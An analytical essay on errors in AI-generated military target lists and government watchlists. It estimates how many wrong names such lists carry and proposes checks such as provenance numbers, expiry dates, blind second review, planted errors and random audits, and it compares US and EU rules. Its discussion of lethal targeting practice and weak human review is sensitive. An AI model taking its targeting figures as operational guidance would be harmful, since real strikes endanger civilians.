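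A better reply is that an army without the list may not limit itself to 50 targets and may bomb less selectively. If it would otherwise attack 37,000 people chosen by analysts with a 5% error rate, 1,850 of them would be wrong targets, and using the program would reduce that number by 1,480, to 370. If it would otherwise attack only 50 people, using the program would add more than 360 wrong targets. The program results in fewer wrong targets only if the army would otherwise attack more than 7,400 people, because 5% of 7,400 is 370.

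Which alternative is realistic depends on the war. Deptula expects that a war with China would involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, compared with a handful in the campaigns against terrorist groups. In such a war, software that made each choice somewhat more accurate could save many lives. However, Deptula thinks tools for avoiding civilian casualties would matter little there because the main targets would be far from civilians.

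In Gaza the software seems to have affected the number of strikes as well as their accuracy. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites a Washington Post investigation that found Israel used AI tools to keep up the pace of strikes after it exhausted the target list it had compiled in the years before the war. The report doesn't establish whether, without new targets, the army would have slowed down or attacked places on weaker evidence. Shanahan said that commanders in every American conflict start asking for more targets after about two weeks, and he questioned the value of hitting a thousand a day if ten well-chosen ones would achieve the aim.

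Lengthening the list can also raise the error rate. A team with 2,000 working hours a year can spend 40 hours on each of 50 names, but only about three minutes on each of 37,000. The longer list will also include people about whom the army has less evidence. A 1% error rate measured on a short list, with plenty of time for review, may therefore rise with the expansion that is assumed to be harmless in the third premise.

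The mistakes may be concentrated as well, since a program that misclassifies rescue workers as fighters because of their pattern of calls will do the same to anyone with that pattern. If most of the 370 people wrongly listed were rescue workers in one city, their deaths would also endanger everyone there who later needed to be pulled from rubble.

The number of wrong names also leaves out bystanders. If one strike in ten killed one bystander, 37,000 strikes would kill 3,700 bystanders, ten times the number of people wrongly listed. Commanders separately decide how many such deaths to tolerate, so a more accurate list would not lower that limit. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Israel raised its limit from one civilian to 15 for each high-level Hamas operative. The Israeli military says that human analysts make the final targeting decisions and comply with the law.

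### What later checks would have to achieve

Later checks would have to catch 99.3% of the 370 wrong names to leave only 2.5. That is a demanding standard, and an army might reasonably accept more than 2.5 errors in a larger war. If the checks caught 80%, which would fit the defenders' claim that they remove "most" errors, 74 wrong names would remain.

Experience in Afghanistan supports the idea that an army can reduce its mistakes. From 2009, CNA studied incidents of civilian harm for the international forces there and helped them change their rules on air strikes and checkpoints. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20% within the first year and continued to fall. When the rates for several types of operation worsened in January 2011, analysts alerted headquarters, which changed its procedures, and the rates fell again. But the forces improved because they had records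 of earlier mistakes to learn from, and a 20% reduction in a year is far from removing most errors before the first attack.

Some newer checks are automated. Palantir's Collateral Concern Check searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and other civilian sites. It always uses the military's no-strike list, and users can add sources such as phone locations or recent photographs. Because these sources can differ from the ones that produced the target, the check could catch mistakes that rereading the original file would miss. However, users choose the extra sources, the search radius and the number of checks. The program looks for civilians near the target, so it might not reveal that the target himself was a civilian.

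Defenders of the fourth premise would need to show how many of the errors missed by earlier stages a check catches. They would need results from checks done at the pace of a real campaign, since a check that works in an hour may fail in the 20 seconds that one Israeli officer described. They would also need to show that officers stop a strike when a check raises a doubt, which commanders reportedly did not do before the strike on the school in Minab. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a nonprofit, thinks AI could help armies harm fewer civilians, but sees a tension between the speed it offers and the time needed to understand who lives around a target.

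None of this can be measured unless somebody finds out afterwards whom the strikes hit. McAuliffe said it is best practice for a different unit from the one that carried out the strike to assess this. The United States has been moving away from such scrutiny. Penn CERL, a centre for ethics and the rule of law at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that the defense secretary decided to scale back the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia by early December 2026, but that in 2025 it had stopped sharing its casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm.

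### Where the record of watchlists and sanctions helps

The history of administrative lists is most relevant to the claim about later checks. American auditors found many faulty watchlist records after routine checks but none in a small sample from the special review of the No Fly List, which suggests that a thorough review can catch errors that routine checks miss. But that review took months, and an army that wants a list quickly is unlikely to wait that long.

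The same history suggests that scale matters. The FBI's fingerprint division nominated tens of thousands of military detainees without reviewing their cases. An agency can handle names in bulk without lowering its standards only if its capacity to examine them grows as fast as the list.

The evidence on whether software makes fewer errors than analysts is only indirect. In the Federal Reserve test of company names and addresses, language models made far fewer false matches than older programs, so software may be able to improve on existing methods. But the researchers knew the right answer for every pair, and nobody has a comparable set of answers for the people on a target list.

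An audit of a watchlist cannot determine how much doubt is acceptable before killing someone, or what an army would do without an AI-generated list. Answering the second question would require evidence of whether commanders who run out of names pause, attack on weaker grounds or bomb whole areas.

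## Checks that would catch compounding mistakes

Each check below supplies something the earlier stages lacked, such as a recent photograph or a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's answer. The checks catch different errors, so an agency would need several.

### Sources, dates and copies

Provenance records stop an analyst from counting one report several times. An agency gives each original report a number, and every summary or database entry that relies on the report carries the same number. If four agencies' accusations against Tomas Varga all come from one port official's tip, software can show the analyst one source instead of four.

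Numbering claims makes more work for the people who write reports, who have to note what they relied on even when they are in a hurry. A claim also becomes hard to trace once somebody retypes it without its number. An agency can discourage this by refusing to list anyone based on an unnumbered claim. In Rahinah Ibrahim's case, Judge Alsup ordered the US government to trace a mistaken No Fly entry through its databases more than nine years after an agent made it, which would have been a routine search with numbered records.

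Expiry dates limit how long stale entries stay on a list, because each entry lapses after a set period unless somebody renews it, as EU sanctions listings do. If a share *r* of entries goes stale each year and reviewers check every entry once in *T* years, about *rT*/2 of the list is stale at any time. At 4% a year, annual reviews leave about 2% of the list stale and reviews every five years leave nearly 10%, but annual reviews take five times as much work.

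The base at Minab shows why the interval between reviews matters. According to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), an NPR story, the attack also hit a public health clinic. Satellite images show a wall between the school and the base by 2016, and one around the clinic from about 2024. A five-year expiry date would have forced a review of the school before the war, but the clinic's review might have happened before its wall was built. Annual reviews would probably have covered both sites after the walls went up. Staff had reviewed the school building several times without correcting its entry, so renewal should require a dated image and a statement of the building's current use, not just a signature.

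Reconciliation catches deletions that never reached some copies of the list. Every night, each database that holds a copy sends back its record numbers and a short code calculated from the contents of each record. If any detail differs, the codes differ too, and the list's keeper gets a report of the mismatches in the morning. If ten databases each have a 95% chance of carrying out a deletion, a second attempt the next day would lower the chance that a copy survives from about 40% to about 2.5%, and a third would lower it to about 0.1%. If one database can't process deletions at all, every attempt will fail, but the same record will keep appearing in the morning report until somebody contacts the database's operator. Reconciliation takes little computing power, but it is harder to persuade other agencies, especially foreign governments, to reveal what they hold.

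Even comparing record counts would help. In January 2005, it would have shown that the two supposedly identical versions of the US watchlist differed by more than 200,000 records.

### Reviewers who can disagree

A second reviewer who does not know the first reviewer's conclusion catches errors that they would otherwise accept out of deference. Investigators recommended this kind of blind review to the FBI after Brandon Mayfield's arrest. When a program has scored the names, the second reviewer should not see the scores either. Blind review of every name doubles the reviewing time, but a sample is enough to show how often reviewers disagree.

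Comparing two blind reviews also gives an estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. If one reviewer finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and *c* errors appear in both reviews, the total is roughly *ab*/*c*. For example, if they find 40 and 30 errors, with 24 in common, the estimated total is 50. They have found 46 between them, so about four remain.

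The formula for estimating total errors from two reviewers' findings gives too low a number if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If both find the same 800 errors out of 1,000, it estimates a total of 800 and leaves out the 200 they missed. The second reviewer should therefore have some different evidence and not know the first reviewer's answer.

A neutral reviewer mostly asks whether the evidence in the file meets the standard, while an advocate looks for evidence the file lacks, like the hotel bill showing that Varga was in Oslo. British courts appoint security-cleared lawyers called special advocates, who see secret evidence and argue for the person it concerns. They generally can't talk to that person after seeing it, so a special advocate might never learn about the hotel. On a target list, where nobody can consult the person at all, an officer could be assigned to argue that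 he is a civilian and given the power to send the file back. At two hours a name, 37,000 names would take 74,000 hours, or about 37 officers working full time for a year. That is a modest number for a national army, though finishing the list within weeks would take many more.

A limit on names per reviewer addresses hurried approval. If an officer may approve at most eight names a day, 100 officers can approve 800, and a commander who wants 1,600 has to find another 100 officers or openly change the rule. Medicine has a precedent in the US federal rules that allow a laboratory worker who screens smears for cancer cells to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours. Laboratories must also re-examine at least a tenth of the cases they judged negative. A limit doesn't ensure careful review, though, because an officer could still approve eight names in two minutes.

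### Planted errors

A supervisor can test whether reviewers are actually checking records by mixing in invented ones with known answers. Airports do this by inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Britain's financial regulator similarly tests sanctions software with artificial names.

Suppose a supervisor adds 50 made-up names that should be rejected to a batch of 1,000 real ones, and the reviewer rejects 30 of the 50. The reviewer catches about 60% of errors. If he also correctly rejected 60 names from the original batch, it probably contained about 100 wrong names, and he missed 40. This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, and a supervisor can't plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of.

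Planting records with deliberate errors also reduces automation bias by giving reviewers regular practice at finding mistakes. Even when the program is rarely wrong, one planted error a day would give an officer a reason to keep looking, as long as he learns afterwards which ones he missed.

A test record left on a sanctions list by mistake might get a stranger's account frozen, and one left on a target list could lead to a missile strike on a made-up address that turns out to be someone's home. Test records should therefore exist only in the reviewing software, and a separate program should confirm that they have been removed before anyone receives the list.

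### How many records an audit needs

Random audits measure how many errors remain after all the other checks. If a share *p* of the entries is wrong, the probability that *n* randomly drawn entries are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

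| Random records checked, with no errors found | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

When a random sample of *n* records contains no errors, 3/*n* is a good approximation of the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate, provided *n* is at least 30. The 15 clean records from the 2007 No Fly review were not drawn at random, but even if they had been, they would have been compatible with an error rate of up to 18%. If an audit of 300 records finds three errors, the best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 2.6%.

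A random sample of 300 records is about as informative for a list of 20,000 as for one of two million, because the length of the list hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. At an hour per record, two auditors could finish in about four weeks. Few other checks provide so much information for so little work, so the shortage of published random audits is hard to excuse.

Confirming a very low error rate takes far more checking. To be 95% confident that no more than two names on an army's list of 37,000 were wrong, auditors would have to check about 23,400 names, most of the list, and find no errors.

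Auditors can also miss errors. If they recognise only half of the wrong listings, finding no errors in a sample of 300 leaves an error rate of 2% plausible, rather than 1%. Auditors can't find people who were wrongly left off by sampling the list, so they also need a sample of the nominations that the agency rejected.

### Errors concentrated in one group

An acceptable average error rate can hide a group for whom the list is very unreliable. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 names on a list have a default birth date, such as 1 January, and 20% of those entries are wrong, compared with 1% of the rest. The overall error rate is only about 2%. Auditors would see the problem far more clearly with a stratified sample, which divides the list into groups and draws a fixed number of entries from each.

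| Group | Names | Wrong names | Expected in a simple random sample of 300 | Expected in a stratified sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default birth date | 500 | 100 | 15 names, 3 errors | 150 names, 30 errors |
| All others | 9,500 | 95 | 285 names, about 3 errors | 150 names, 1 or 2 errors |

Auditors using the simple sample would typically report an error rate of 2%, which is right for the whole list. But three errors among the 15 sampled names with default birth dates are compatible with an error rate of anything from about 4% to 48% for that group, so the auditors could not be sure that its rate was much higher than the rest of the list's. Thirty errors among 150 names from the group narrow the range to about 14% to 27%.

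Auditors then have to weight the results by the size of each group. Records with default dates make up 5% of the list, so the overall error rate is 5% × 20% + 95% × 1%, or 1.95%. Dividing the total errors by the 300 records would instead give about 10%.

A simple random sample can miss a small group entirely. If one embassy had nominated 50 of the 10,000 people, a random sample of 300 would have a 22% chance of including none of them, even if every one was on the list by mistake. Auditors have to suspect a group before they can sample it separately. Good candidates for separate sampling are names from one nominating office, names with several common spellings, and names that a program added after officers lowered its cut-off.

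### What the watchlist rules require

American watchlisting rules are strongest when a person is first added to a list. The Intercept's *March 2013 Watchlisting Guidance* (2013), a leaked copy of the rules, has chapters on the minimum identifying details and evidence needed for a nomination, and a section on redress. The government doesn't publish the guidance, so outsiders can't easily tell how agencies test entries later. GAO's recommendations included monitoring whether quality control happens on time, and all seven agencies that commented agreed with the recommendations directed to them. This suggests that quality checks exist but that some agencies weren't tracking delays.

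Information from the field is also incomplete. In January 2026, GAO reported that 12 of the 26 police and other local law enforcement bodies it interviewed in four states said officers did not consistently report possible encounters with listed people. When an encounter goes unreported, reviewers can't use it to correct an old address or notice that a record keeps matching the wrong man. Reviewers may also have more work, since Devdiscourse's *FBI Expands Terror Watch List Amid New Cartel and Gang Designations*, a summary of Reuters reporting, says the FBI is urging local police to submit the names of people connected to drug cartels and gangs.

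The *Terrorist Watchlist Data Accuracy and Transparency Act* (H.R. 4971, 2025), a bill in Congress, would add several of the missing checks. The Department of Homeland Security would review each nomination to the watchlist before sending it, re-examine all its nominations of Americans every year, and run random audits every month. If an entry failed one of these checks, the department would have 24 hours to notify the watchlist's keepers. If the keepers had not made the correction within 30 days of the department's request, the department would have to ask them why.

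The bill sets no sample size, and its "random audit program" is supposed to review "all" nominations, so it is unclear whether the audits would use samples. The department would also be auditing itself. Its annual report to Congress would include the number of people it had referred for correction, but not necessarily the number of entries it had examined, so Congress might be unable to calculate an error rate.

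The bill would also require officials to determine that every nomination was "free from error". They can check that a clerk copied a birth date correctly, but they often can't establish that an informant told the truth. The bill covers only Homeland Security's nominations, so it would not have caught the closed FBI cases that auditors found in 2009. The tracking site wtfvote.us records no action since August 2025, when the bill went to a subcommittee. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it.

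### What the targeting rules require

The Pentagon's best-known policy on military AI, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense), mostly concerns a later stage than the making of lists. It applies to the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which differ in whether a human operator selected the target. If a program recommends a man as a target, an officer approves the name in 20 seconds and a pilot drops an ordinary bomb, a human has selected the target. The directive's special review for autonomous weapons would probably not apply, although the program did most of the selecting. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a wider lack of agreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

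The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them clearly. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists similar phrases from Britain ("appropriate human oversight") and NATO ("appropriate levels of judgment and care"). None of these phrases specifies how long an officer should spend on a name or what evidence to examine.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI quickly. His memorandum also calls for "rigorous" testing, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid rewrite might shorten testing or limit human judgment. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to have been made public by early December.

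A Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would put human oversight into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Military AI systems would have to record the data and logic behind each target selection, and the Pentagon would keep a central file of failures and near misses. Those records would make provenance checks and later audits much easier, but the reported provisions don't require either. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the systems work in realistic conditions, although the administration had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

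The committee sent the bill to the full Senate in June 2026, so these were still proposals. In July, a bipartisan group in the House also pushed for human oversight of AI weapons. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) described the defence bill as the most likely place for any limits. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026), called the Senate provision a step forward but warned that it might preserve only "the appearance of human control".

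Target vetting, the check that would be most useful against old intelligence, is optional under US doctrine. The Pentagon's civilian-protection teams provided another check by helping to compile no-strike lists and confirm that targets were military. These teams can disagree with targeting staff because their job is different, so they come close to being advocates for the people who might be hit. Hegseth cut them by 90%, according to the NPR story. A US official told NPR that some commands were paying for such analysts out of their own budgets, so the check depends on each commander's priorities.

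Congress has asked questions about this but has little information. Stewart and Ali reported that in July more than two dozen senators demanded a plan with specific corrective actions to prevent another strike like the one at Minab. On 16 September, a House body that can't itself advance legislation held a hearing in Washington on AI targeting. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None was from the Pentagon, so none could describe from the inside how officers had checked the targets. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn have since drawn up questions for Defense Department officials about AI targeting and the protections for civilians, in *Questions for Congress* (2026). The size and results of any random audit are among the most useful things Congress could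 ask for.

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, including many that police and border agencies use, but these rules don't apply yet. When they do, developers will have to build in automatic logs, and the people overseeing a system must be made aware of automation bias. For some biometric identification systems, at least two qualified people will have to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though governments can waive this for police and border work. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover a European army's target list or a spy agency's watchlist.

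| Check | H.R. 4971 | Senate draft on military AI, as reported | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | No | Records of target-selection data and logic | Automatic logs |
| Expiry or re-verification | Yearly, for Americans | No | No |
| Blind second opinion | No | No | Two people confirm some biometric matches, not necessarily blind |
| Random audits | Monthly, with no sample size | No | No |
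| Planted errors | No | No | No |
| Reconciliation | Notice in 24 hours, follow-up after 30 days | No | No |
| Limit on names per reviewer | No | No | No |
| Advocate for the listed person | No | No | No |

### Delay, secrecy and missed threats

Military leaders object most often to delay. Hegseth told senators that "we absolutely have to stay ahead" on AI and mentioned targeting cycles as one area where it gives an advantage (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). Requirements for human judgment have long caused friction between buying weapons quickly and reviewing them properly (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

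But many of the checks cause no delay during a battle. Reconciliation runs overnight, auditors can review old entries while others plan new strikes, and staff can re-verify fixed sites before a war starts. If a database holds 20,000 sites and each takes half an hour to check, five analysts could finish in a year. Small Wars Journal quotes the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who blamed the Minab strike on people who had failed to update a database and others who "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". The database had gone uncorrected for years, so there had been plenty of time to fix it before the strike.

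Delay is a much stronger objection to a second review when the target will drive away in ten minutes. Requiring a human decision before a killing need not take away a commander's authority to fight, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) argues, but some targets will escape while someone checks.

Governments also object that checks would expose secrets. Even before the current dispute, the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on its reviews of particular weapons. But a provenance number can show that two reports share a source without revealing who the source is, and auditors can hold security clearances. They can also publish a result such as "three of 300 randomly drawn entries were wrong" without identifying anyone. Results for small groups are riskier because they could reveal which communities an agency watches, so they may be better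 reported to a closed congressional committee.

Secrecy makes the auditor's independence more important, because the public can't check the work. According to Nguyen and Horowitz, Trump's June memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. A commander who wants more targets could therefore also be responsible for finding out how many were wrong.

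Stricter checks remove real threats as well as innocent people, which is the most difficult objection to them. Suppose each of two independent reviewers wrongly rejects 5% of correct names and wrongly approves 20% of incorrect ones. If both must approve, the list loses nearly 10% of the people who belong on it and keeps 4% of the wrong names. If a third such reviewer settles disagreements, the list loses less than 1% of the people who belong on it but keeps about 10% of the wrong names.

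For a watchlist that leads to a bag search, it is reasonable to use the third reviewer. An overdue entry on such a list could carry milder consequences until somebody reviews it, so that a missed deadline would not remove a suspect from the list. The First Additional Protocol treats a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so a disagreement between reviewers or an overdue check should take a name off a target list until someone resolves it.
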